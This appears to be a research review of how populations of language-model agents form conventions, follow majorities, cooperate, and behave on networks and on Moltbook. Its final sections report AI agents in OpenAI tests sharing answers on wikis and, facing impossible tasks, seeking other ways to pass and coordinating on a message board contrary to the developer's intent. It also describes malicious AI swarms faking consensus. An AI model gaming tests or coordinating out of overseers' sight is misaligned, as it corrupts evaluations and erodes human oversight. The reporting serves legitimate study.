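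Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. De Marzo and colleagues also let a group of 150 Llama 3 agents split whenever it failed to agree, with each opinion forming a new group. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together, and one group of 25 quickly reached full agreement. The models did about as well at plain counting tasks whatever the length of the list, so the failures to agree weren't simply a result of long lists confusing them.

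These figures come from the preprint of a paper published in *Science Advances* in 2026. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports the same pattern, with the strongest models staying coordinated in groups of over a thousand. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo says that every model tested follows the same law, with one number that differs between models. In the preprint, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and sometimes went slightly against a small majority.

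Models with higher scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning had larger critical group sizes. This trend is plausible but is based on only a few models, and the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree in a group of 1,000 comes from a single run. The preprint also compares the models' limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain around 200 relationships. This comparison is weaker, because each agent saw a complete, current list of everyone's opinions and nobody tested whether 200 people with such a list would agree.

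Larger groups became more predictable in Flint's simulations but less able to agree in De Marzo's, so there is no general rule that bigger groups of agents agree more or less. The effect of size probably depends on whether adding agents changes what each one sees. In Flint's naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time and remembers five games, however large the population is, so adding agents doesn't change its instructions. In De Marzo's task, every additional agent lengthens the list each agent sees, and a longer list makes agents less likely to follow the majority.

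### When cooperation has a cost

Many agents will share resources that they can overuse, such as an online service with limited capacity. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents on three games in which a choice that benefits one player can hurt the group. In a public-goods game, each player keeps one point or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. In a collective-risk game, everyone gets two points if at least half of the players give one up. In a common-resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much.

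Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into short programs. Half of the instructions were for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half were for one that served the player, using words such as "selfish". The resulting 9,216 programs played in groups for 20 rounds, and the models chose no moves during play.

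The researchers then imagined 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who sometimes copied users with higher scores. A user who compared results with an equally successful one switched to that user's choice half the time, and the probability rose to at most 73% as the gap in scores grew. After 2,000 generations, the averages over 100 runs were:

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
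|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the total score, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible result and 100% is the best. The 23% in the collective-risk game is about what groups of 64 would get if nobody ever contributed. That is above 0% because the worst result comes when contributions just miss the target and players get nothing for what they contributed.

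Much of the damage from larger groups comes from the rules of the game and would occur without language models. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes one point gets back half a point in a group of four, but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then score well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 cooperators hardly ever forms by chance.

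A model that looks cooperative in one game or at one group size may not be cooperative in another. In the public-goods game, when all the programs were written from selfish instructions, Gemini's kept welfare fairly high, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result. But in the common-resource game, groups of 64 Gemini programs reached only half of the possible welfare even when all of them were meant to serve the group. Gemini's groups of four had done well with any mixture of selfish and group-serving programs.

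In the study, users deploy fixed strategies and imitate success, and they cannot communicate or punish anyone. Real agents could negotiate or revise their plans, and real users might not copy whoever earns most. Willis and colleagues therefore present their results as a sign of where the risks lie, not as a forecast.

### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Language models are trained on text about coordination games, so they may be reproducing published results when they play them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the instructions from the naming game and asked whether the set-up reminded them of anything. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg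 conclude that populations of such models can't be shown to organise themselves as people do, because the models may just be reproducing the literature.

They also objected that the simulation's code limited an agent to the last word that had worked, which would make agreement trivial. This doesn't explain the later results. In the simulations of Flint and colleagues, agents kept a record of their last five games whether or not the words had matched, and nearly all populations still converged.

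Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, repeated the questioning and asked the models how many players there were. The models always answered two. If they believed this and stuck to the first word that worked, the population would not agree on one word, because different pairs first match on different words. The reply also points out that models following a script would not let a committed minority overturn a settled word, nor would they abandon one spontaneously, as Llama 3.1 did.

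The reply is convincing about collective bias. The literature on coordination games gives no reason to expect Llama agents to settle on M rather than Q, or a preference to reverse at six agents. Barrie and Törnberg's explanation is more plausible for the simpler finding that agents repeat what worked. That would make language models poor evidence about how human conventions arise, but it matters much less for predicting what AI agents will do, because the agents people use were trained on the same literature.

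### Wording, meaning and newer models

The results could still be artefacts of how the researchers phrased a few instructions, though they checked this fairly thoroughly. Ashery and colleagues found the same behaviour with differently worded instructions and other labels. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings, four pairs of names and three temperatures. These changes made little or no difference to the most advanced models and some difference to weaker ones. Flint and colleagues let agents add a short justification to each choice. Populations still developed preferences from a neutral start, and these were stronger in larger populations, but whether preferences also reverse when agents give justifications remains to be tested.

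It is less clear what happens when the options mean something. When De Marzo and colleagues named the two opinions "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that their choices no longer followed the usual curve. Agents that all held the same opinion no longer reliably kept it when it was called "no". A majority can therefore have less influence when agents favour one answer, for a reason or just out of habit.

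Agreement can also be harmful when one answer is correct. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a follow-up study by De Marzo's team in which groups of agents agreed completely on wrong decisions. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chawla, Dziri, Sun, Zhang and others, reports that group failures arose frequently in repeated trials of tasks closer to office work, such as competing for computing resources or passing a job from one agent to the next. The problems therefore also occur outside the naming game and its meaningless words, although the game's precise thresholds may well not apply elsewhere.

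None of the studies of word choice or majority-following described here used the most capable models of 2026. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are all from 2024. Willis and colleagues used newer models, but small and inexpensive ones with little time to reason. The agents in Flint's and De Marzo's experiments also had to answer before writing out any reasoning. Flint and colleagues chose this because the wording of the reasoning could itself introduce a bias. Many current agents reason first, which could weaken a bias if they notice that the two words are equivalent, or strengthen it if they all reason alike.

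Another gap is that every population in the naming game consisted of copies of one model. Since populations of one model can settle on the opposite word from populations of another, a mixed population might split, take much longer to agree, or follow whichever model switches words least readily. Researchers could easily answer part of this question, because they already have probability tables for four models and would only need to simulate games between agents that use different tables.

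## Does it matter who is connected to whom?

In the naming-game experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Agents in real use may deal mostly with a few regular contacts, and some have far more contacts than others. Two papers from October 2026, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* by Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) and *Network Topology Does Not Matter* by Dhayalkar (2026), tested whether this pattern of connections, or topology, changes what a population does. The papers conflict less than their titles do, because Passaro and colleagues mainly measured how fast a population agrees and how easily a minority can overturn the agreement, while Dhayalkar measured what the population ends up believing on average.

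### The naming game on four networks

Passaro and colleagues reused Flint and colleagues' probability tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each population had between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, all using one model's table to choose between two words. The agents played only with their own contacts, on one of four kinds of network. With 10,000 agents, the networks were:

| Network | Average number of contacts | How contacts vary |
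|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9,999 | Everyone has the same number |
| Unequal | 8.6 | From 4 to as many as 100 |
| Nearly equal | 4.8 | Most have 4 or 5 |
| Equal | 4 | Everyone has exactly 4 |

For three of the four models, populations generally agreed fastest when fully connected and slowest when each agent had four contacts. With four contacts per agent, QwQ populations took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected ones, depending on the pair of words. With 16 contacts per agent, they never took more than 1.8 times as long, so a modest number of extra contacts removed most of the delay. Llama did not follow this pattern, and for three pairs of words its fully connected populations were slowest and those with four contacts per agent were fastest.

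Sparse networks can delay agreement because neighbours settle on a word and keep confirming it to one another, even if the rest of the population prefers the other word. To test this on the unequal network, Passaro and colleagues ran the same populations but changed each agent's contacts before every game, keeping the number of contacts the same. Agreement then came 14% sooner in the median case and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases.

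The network's structure rarely changed which word won. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 ended in agreement in every run, and in 40 of those 42 the same word won most runs on every network. The other two both involved GPT-4o. Its fully connected populations nearly always settled on "she" over "he", but when every agent had four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The reversal became more reliable in larger populations, so it can't be a product of chance in small ones.

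The other two combinations involved Llama. Populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when fully connected, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. When the contacts kept changing, the populations again failed to agree. Fixed contacts usually delay agreement, but here they made it possible. They hardly helped with "less" and "more", where only a tenth of the smallest populations agreed and none of the larger ones did.

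### Why a few hubs can outweigh many others

Passaro and colleagues also measured the critical mass in populations of 10,000 agents. A committed minority counted as large enough if it overturned the established word in at least half of 200 runs. On the unequal network, the critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents were:

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass | Their share of all connections |
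|---|---|---|
| Members with the most contacts | 3% | About 16% |
| Random members | 16% | 16% |
| Members with the fewest contacts | 35% | About 17% |

The last column shows the committed agents' contacts as a share of everyone's contacts. Passaro and colleagues do not report this share, but it follows from how they distributed contacts. The best-connected 2.5% of members have about 55 contacts each, compared with an average of 8.6, so together they have about 16% of all contacts. The least-connected members would have to make up more than a third of the population to have as many.

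The same calculation works for the nearly equal network, where the median critical masses of 6%, 13% and 15% each correspond to about 13% of all connections. The outcome seems to depend on how often an ordinary agent meets a committed one. This is only a rough rule, because each median summarises 88 cases that differ widely. In six of nine word pairs, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to make Llama populations drop their less favoured word, but some populations kept their word until every agent was committed to the other.

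Even when committed agents were placed at random, sparse networks were often easier to overturn than fully connected ones. To make Phi-4 populations give up their less favoured word, the committed minority had to reach 26% when all agents could meet, but only 10% when each agent had four contacts. This is probably because random placement spreads committed agents unevenly. If they make up 10% of the population, about one agent in 20 has at least two of them among its four contacts and meets them repeatedly. Those agents may switch and then influence their other neighbours. But the pattern held in only five of the eight combinations of model and favoured or less favoured word, and Llama's favoured words were harder to overturn on sparse networks.

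A test in which anyone can meet anyone may therefore make a population look more stable than it will be in use. It also can't show the effect of hubs, because a fully connected population has none.

### A population that averages its opinions

Dhayalkar tested a much older theory, in which people revise their opinions by averaging them with those of their contacts. If *xⱼ*(*t*) is agent *j*'s opinion at step *t*, agent *i*'s next opinion is

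*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼ* *xⱼ*(*t*)

The weight *Wᵢⱼ* is how much *i* listens to *j*. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If an agent thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true, hears a contact say 80% and gives both opinions equal weight, its new estimate is 50%.

In this theory, a connected population ends up agreeing, and how quickly it agrees depends on the network's algebraic connectivity. This number is zero if the network is in separate pieces and higher when the network is harder to split. For 12 agents, it is about 0.27 in a ring, 1 in a star around a hub, and 12 when everyone is connected to everyone.

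Dhayalkar tested three assumptions of the theory:

- **Convexity:** an agent's new opinion is never more extreme than the opinions it has just seen, including its own.
- **Conservation:** agents' changes of opinion cancel out, so the population's average stays where it started.
- **Content independence:** the weight an agent gives a contact depends on their connection, not on what the contact writes.

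The tests used eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model received a chat in which it had already put a probability on a claim, such as "Bats are blind". It then read another participant's estimate and revised its own. Each model went through 8,820 of these exchanges, covering every combination of seven starting positions, seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims. Each also took 315 tests in which it reconsidered its estimate without hearing from anyone, which brought the total for all eight models to 73,080.

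To measure a peer's influence, Dhayalkar divided the change in the agent's estimate by the initial gap between the two estimates:

*λ* = (*xᵢ*′ − *xᵢ*) / (*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ*′ is the new estimate. An agent that starts at 20% and hears 80% has a *λ* of 0.5 if it moves to 50%. If it drops to 10%, *λ* is about −0.17, which no set of weights in the averaging model can produce.

All three assumptions failed. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of new estimates fell outside the range of the two the agent had seen. When the agent and its peer started at least 30 percentage points apart, the agent moved away from the peer in 5% to 24% of exchanges. The average of a pair's estimates typically shifted by 7 to 25 points instead of staying the same. Wording also affected the results. Simulated populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at an average of 30% when peers sounded certain and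 61% when they sounded unsure, although the numbers the peers gave followed the same rules in both cases.

In some of these failures, the model may be returning to an answer its training favours rather than reacting against the peer. Suppose the chat makes a model start at 80% for "Bats are blind", and a peer gives 95%. If the model's training favours a low answer, its estimate may go back to 60%, which looks like a move away from the peer. Dhayalkar partly allowed for this by counting only the out-of-range estimates that went against the model's drift when it received no peer estimates. For seven of the eight models, that share was 13% or less.

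One could therefore keep much of the averaging model and add a pull towards the answer *s* that the model itself favours. If this pull closes a fraction *b* of the gap at each step, and the agents' other changes cancel out, the population's average *m* follows

new *m* = (1 − *b*)*m* + *bs*

With *b* at 10%, about 4% of the original gap remains after 30 steps, so the starting opinions hardly matter. The network does not appear in the equation. This version still can't explain the effect of wording, but it shows how copies of one model could reach the same average on very different networks.

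### What the population ends up believing

Dhayalkar first ran 640 populations of 12 real agents on four network topologies. Changing the topology moved a model's final estimate for false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82 points. Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks, replacing the models with tables of their measured responses. Each agent heard from one random contact per round for 30 rounds. For all eight models, algebraic connectivity and the average number of contacts explained essentially none of the variation in the final average opinion.

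This is good evidence that topology had little effect on the average in these tests, but it doesn't contradict the classical theory as much as the paper suggests. The theory uses connectivity to predict how fast opinions converge, not where they end up. If starting opinions are scattered at random over a large network, plain averaging also leaves the population close to its original average, however its members are connected. Some populations did contradict the theory by ending in nearly the same place wherever they started.

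For four of the eight models, populations of agents usually came to believe false claims. Populations using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 83% of simulated runs on false claims, while those using the 3-billion-parameter version rejected them, so a larger model was not always safer. These population results come from only two myths, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only a tenth of their brains.

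Conversation can also make agents more accurate. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied over 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, the groups became more accurate as they talked, and agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence. On political statements, discussion often moved opinions to the right. In Zou's fitted model, some connections pull opinions together and others push them apart, though the pull is stronger overall. The connections that push opinions apart fit Dhayalkar's finding that agents sometimes move away from a peer.

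### What would decide between the two studies?

In both studies, the choice of network had little effect on the final outcome. Passaro and colleagues found that the same word won on every network in 40 of 42 cases, and Dhayalkar found nearly the same average opinion on every network. Passaro and colleagues also found large differences in speed, but a population can take 12 times as long and still reach the same result.

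Passaro's and Dhayalkar's simulations differ more over the effect of committed agents. In Passaro's, a large enough minority of them overturned the established word. In Dhayalkar's, committed agents who always gave 95% as their answer moved the final average by at most 15 percentage points, but they often prevented agreement. When they made up 10% of the population, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 91% to 17% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to zero for Llama.

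Part of this difference may come from how Dhayalkar set up the test. The committed share never exceeded 10%, whereas randomly placed committed agents in Passaro's unequal network typically had to make up 16%. Dhayalkar also did not compare hubs with other positions, and stopped every run after 30 rounds. The definition of agreement may also matter, because a population counted as agreeing if the standard deviation of its opinions was below 12 percentage points. Suppose 90% of agents agree exactly on 35% while the committed 10% stay at 95%. If the calculation includes the committed agents, the standard deviation is 18 points, so the population counts as divided even though all the agents that can change their opinion agree.

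The tasks also differ, and this could matter more. In the naming game neither word is correct, but a model asked about the Great Wall has learned something about it in training. The model may resist a committed minority because of what it learned, or because it drifts towards a particular answer.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same models both tasks on the same networks. They would raise the committed share from zero to 50% and place the committed agents at hubs, at random or among the least connected members. Each run would continue until opinions stopped changing, and the results would count only agents who were free to change. Some claims should be about invented facts, so that the models have no learned answer. If populations resisted committed agents on real claims but followed them on invented ones, prior knowledge would be the likely cause. If populations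 followed committed agents on both kinds of claim once the minority passed some size, Dhayalkar's 10% limit would explain most of the disagreement. Both papers already replace models with tables of responses, so researchers could simulate most of this with little compute and check the results with a few populations of real agents.

### Which model is connected to which?

Both studies used populations of identical models, so they could not show whether it matters which model an agent is connected to. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs drawn from seven open models. Both agents in a pair first labelled the same short text, for example as sarcastic or not, and explained their choice. If they disagreed, one of them, the listener, saw the other's label and explanation and then chose again. The researchers repeated each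 step ten times per text and scored influence from 0, when the listener's choices did not change, to 1, when it always switched.

Most scores were above 0.5. They depended more on which model was listening than on which was trying to persuade it. The standard deviation was 0.19 across listeners and 0.10 across persuaders. A model that answered consistently when alone was not harder to persuade. For example, Gemma 27B nearly always gave a text the same label in the sarcasm task, yet its average score as a listener was 0.89. In mixed pairs of large and small Gemma or Llama models, the small model was at least as influential as the large one.

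Exchanges could also backfire and make the listener more likely to repeat its original answer. This happened in about 15% of cases in the sarcasm task and 7% in an easier one. One reason was that agents could see their own earlier answers. Llama 70B's influence on Qwen 72B was 0.13 when Qwen could see its earlier answer and 0.76 when it could not. Changing what agents remember may therefore affect their influence on one another as much as changing the models does.

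Developers therefore need to test the combinations of models they plan to use. Which model occupies a hub may also matter, because a model that changes its answer easily could pick up mistakes from many contacts and pass them on to the rest. This idea about hubs remains a hypothesis, since Laustsen and colleagues tested only pairs of models that had a single exchange and chose between two labels.

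### Swarms that try to sway opinion

A population with more than two options may be easier to overturn than tests with only two words suggest. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping* (2026), by Flint and colleagues, for the finding that a population can move from one convention to another through a third, which changes how large a committed minority has to be. In an invented example, moving a population directly from A to C takes a minority of 30%, while moving it from A to B and then from B to C takes only 12% each time. Flint and colleagues studied this in well-mixed populations, so how it works in networks with hubs is an open question.

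In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about groups of AI agents that someone runs to sway human opinion. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could make one operator's view look like agreement among many independent people, because people judge what others think from the small part of a network they can see.

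Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms might work from the edge of a social network instead of its centre, because political mobilisation often begins there. This may still be compatible with the advantage of hubs, because Passaro and colleagues measured that advantage by the number of agents needed and did not include the effort of getting them into position. Software can create peripheral accounts in large numbers, but a well-connected position in human society can take years to earn. The critical masses in the naming game come from AI agents matching words, so they can't be used to estimate how many accounts it would take to change people's political views.

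The evidence that swarms can do this is still limited, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. In their main historical example, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues partly attribute this to the limits of human operators, which AI could remove. But the example also shows that a large volume of messages may reach few people and persuade hardly any of them.

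As a first defence, they propose that platforms continuously look for coordination between accounts that would be unlikely among independent people, without having to judge whether each post is true. But real grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar activity, and swarms may learn to imitate these campaigns.

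## What have large numbers of AI agents done when they met in practice?

In 2026, large numbers of language-model agents also met outside experiments, where researchers decide what agents do, whom they meet and when they stop. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they wrote millions of posts but seldom held a conversation. In July, about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages during a security test in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had meant to keep them apart. Within days they had coordinators, a division of labour and rules. A smaller episode on a German wiki in May and June helps explain why these two cases went so differently.

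### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, vote and comment on each other's posts, and reply to each other's comments. Each agent has a human owner, who runs it with an open-source program called OpenClaw. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file, and a second file, which Moltbook supplies, lists suggested activities on the site. OpenClaw wakes the agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent reads the feed, posts or comments if it chooses to, and goes dormant again.

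*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. The site later claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or 88 agents per owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site until 6 October and found that about 185,000 agents had posted or commented, producing 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Activity peaked soon after the launch, at about 124,000 active agents a week, and then fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents began posting or commenting each day.

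Much of this activity was spam. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 0.8% of the posts because bots had flooded them, and those posts held about half of all the comments collected. In the early data, Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator's script ran all four. A study that includes such spam can mistake one person's script for the behaviour of a population.

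### Where Moltbook resembled a human platform

With the flooded posts removed, De Marzo and colleagues found several patterns familiar from human platforms. Most posts received little attention and a few received a great deal. According to the curve they fitted, a post was about 17 times as likely to reach 100 comments as 1,000. Similar curves for Reddit imply a factor of between five and eight. These ratios are approximate, because another type of curve fitted the Moltbook data better.

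Interest in a Moltbook post also faded at a similar pace to interest in a Twitter post. Earlier research had found that a Twitter conversation's percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to its age, so the rate after ten hours is a tenth of the rate after one. On Moltbook, the rate fell slightly more steeply over the same period, to about a seventeenth.

These similarities are weak evidence that agents behave like people. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by votes, which gives early leaders more visibility, much as the ranked column of songs did in the Music Lab experiment. That would make attention unequal whether people or agents voted.

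On Moltbook, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it gets about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, contentious topics or the author's standing could explain the difference, and whether votes stopped arriving before comments did. None of these explained it, and the cause is still unknown.

### Many comments, few conversations

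Moltbook discussions with more agents did not tend to have longer chains of replies. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain was typically three comments long and rarely more than seven.

Agents also rarely commented on the posts of agents who had commented on theirs. Li built a network of 22,620 accounts, linking one account to another if it had commented on the other's posts. Only 1.09% of the 68,207 links were reciprocated, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. The 1.09% is probably too low, because Li had collected only about 12% of all comments and so would have missed many replies. About 86% of first contacts came from commenting on a new post, and fewer than 1% from mentioning another agent by name.

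Fuller data suggest the same, however. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit's users had just become able to create communities. It examined how groups of three accounts commented on one another. On Moltbook, the most common patterns resembled broadcasts, with few comments in return, while Reddit had more mutual exchanges and chains. The paper's totals also show that only a quarter of Moltbook's active accounts commented at all, compared with 41% on Reddit. Those that did averaged about 390 comments each, against 62 on Reddit, though spam inflates the Moltbook figure.

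Di Ciocco and colleagues also used a language model to convert post titles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distances between them. Posts within a Moltbook community were more alike than posts within a Reddit community, but Moltbook's communities were harder to tell apart. Over time, the content of Moltbook's communities also became less related to their names.

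*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) attributes Moltbook's concentrated structure to how the site arranges interaction, not to any limit in the agents' abilities. Even with suspicious accounts excluded, the agents' numbers of contacts had a Gini coefficient of 0.78, compared with 0.37 for face-to-face contacts among 403 people at an event. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody can talk face to face with thousands of people. The emphasis on design is still plausible, because an agent that wakes every few hours to a feed of new posts has little reason to return to an old conversation, and nothing it is trying to do depends on an answer.

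De Marzo and colleagues warn that this structure also makes the network fragile. In theory, when a few hubs have a huge number of contacts, even a barely infectious rumour can keep spreading because it soon reaches a hub. But they did not trace any false claim through Moltbook, where short threads and quickly fading posts would make it harder for one to spread. The warning is a reasonable hypothesis about networks of agents that pass on what they read, but Moltbook's agents seem to have done little of that.

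### Who was really posting?

Moltbook became famous because its agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Li's study is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the agents did these things by themselves.

Li's method relies on OpenClaw's regular wake-up times. An agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, but a person telling it to post will make the intervals irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. Intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, and intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 and 4 hours give one above 1. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above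 1 as under human influence.

Of 55,932 accounts active in the first two weeks, 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough to calculate the ratio. By this measure, 15.3% of them were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence and the rest were unclear. Li then looked for the first account to mention each of six well-known themes, and checked whether the theme became rarer after a security breach had shut the site down for a few days:

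| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

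Li concludes that the stories came overwhelmingly from people, but the timing evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the four first accounts that Li could classify was clearly autonomous, but four accounts drawn at random from the 9,838 would include no clearly autonomous ones about half the time. The stories also declined after the shutdown, but one would expect that of any fashion, whether people or agents had started it.

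The ratio can also misjudge an agent that nobody is prompting. If an agent wakes at regular times and posts with probability *p* each time, its ratio is

√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts on half of its visits therefore scores 0.71 and counts as unclear. It has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

The shutdown may have distorted the ratios further. Li describes it as lasting 44 hours, but the start and end times given are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would have one 68-hour gap in its record, and that gap alone would typically push its ratio above 1.5. Li mentions removing intervals shorter than a second, but doesn't mention removing this gap. In two short periods after the restart, which don't contain the gap, the same method classed 48% and then 39% of accounts as autonomous. For 30 January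 to 2 February, which includes the busiest days before the shutdown, it classed only 9% as autonomous. The 9% figure fits Li's view that people were prompting many of the agents, but at least three of the six themes had already appeared by 29 January.

The same gap weakens Li's main check on the method. When the site came back, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, which Li takes as a sign that people were operating those accounts. But accounts that returned quickly are also more likely to have posts on both sides of the gap. Elsewhere, Li writes that the regular agents returned first, which contradicts the result of the check.

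Other evidence against the stories is stronger. Li recounts that the news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several of the most famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. The phrase "my human" appeared in Moltbook's suggestions to agents. The timing method cannot settle who started the religion or the talk of a secret language, but given these findings, neither story is usable evidence of what agents do by themselves.

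De Marzo and colleagues object that there was too much activity for people to have controlled it post by post. But the peak of nearly 43,000 posts a day was only two or three per owner, so people could have prompted many of them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues more cautiously that public posts alone are not enough to tell how far an agent acted on its own. Owners probably supplied the ideas for many posts that agents then wrote, and these don't fit a simple division into human and autonomous posts.

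### Passing on answers through a wiki

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents appeared on a few small German wikis while OpenAI was testing them on series of five or six timed questions, which they had to answer from public statistics websites. Each test lasted an hour or two, and the agent kept no memory of it. Without being asked, agents that had reached a later question began writing the questions and their answers on the wikis, where agents further behind could find and use them. Four independent researchers published the record in September, and OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter.

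The record preserves each page as it was before every edit, so it shows what an agent could have seen before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used this record to study 1,201 usernames that had edited pages about the test, and found that agents mostly copied what they could see. When an agent joined an existing page, the probability that it chose a particular page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits. Agents could call themselves anything, but 432 of the names contained "Open", 295 contained "Agent", and only 6% of the pieces that made up the names were new.

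The agents' wording followed a similar rule. Suppose two forms compete, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of questions. If *s* is the share of "R4" on the page, the probability that an agent writes "R4" is

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*

Here *a* is the probability that an agent writes "R4" when the page contains only "#4", and *b* is the probability that it writes "#4" when the page contains only "R4". The sum of *a* and *b* averaged 9% for terms that the agents had coined on the wiki. It averaged 28% for habits such as capital letters, because the model already tended to write these a certain way. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 4%, an agent on a page that uses "R4" 80% of the time writes "R4" 78% of the time.

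Without *a* and *b*, this would be the rule by which two equally good songs divide their downloads, so early luck largely decides which form becomes most common. As a result, each page is fairly consistent, but the most common form differs between pages. Simulated agents that did little more than copy reproduced these patterns well. For example, 2.8% of simulated pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the wiki.

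This is good evidence about how the agents' habits spread, although the record can't show what they actually read, and one agent may have used several names. It also doesn't explain why they began sharing answers. De Marzo and colleagues conclude from their model that whoever writes first could steer such a population, but nobody has tested this by planting a term and watching what happens. There may be more cases to study. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the researchers have found ten more websites where agents communicated, and that nobody has traced most of them to a company.

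### A message board in July

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened instead. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (ICT Business) reports that these agents were a different group from those on the wiki.

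By the test creators' own estimate, 30–40% of the target programs could not be beaten in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some of them noticed traces of other agents at work. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help where others could read it. The exchange then grew quickly:

| Time since the first message | Agents taking part | Messages |
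|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
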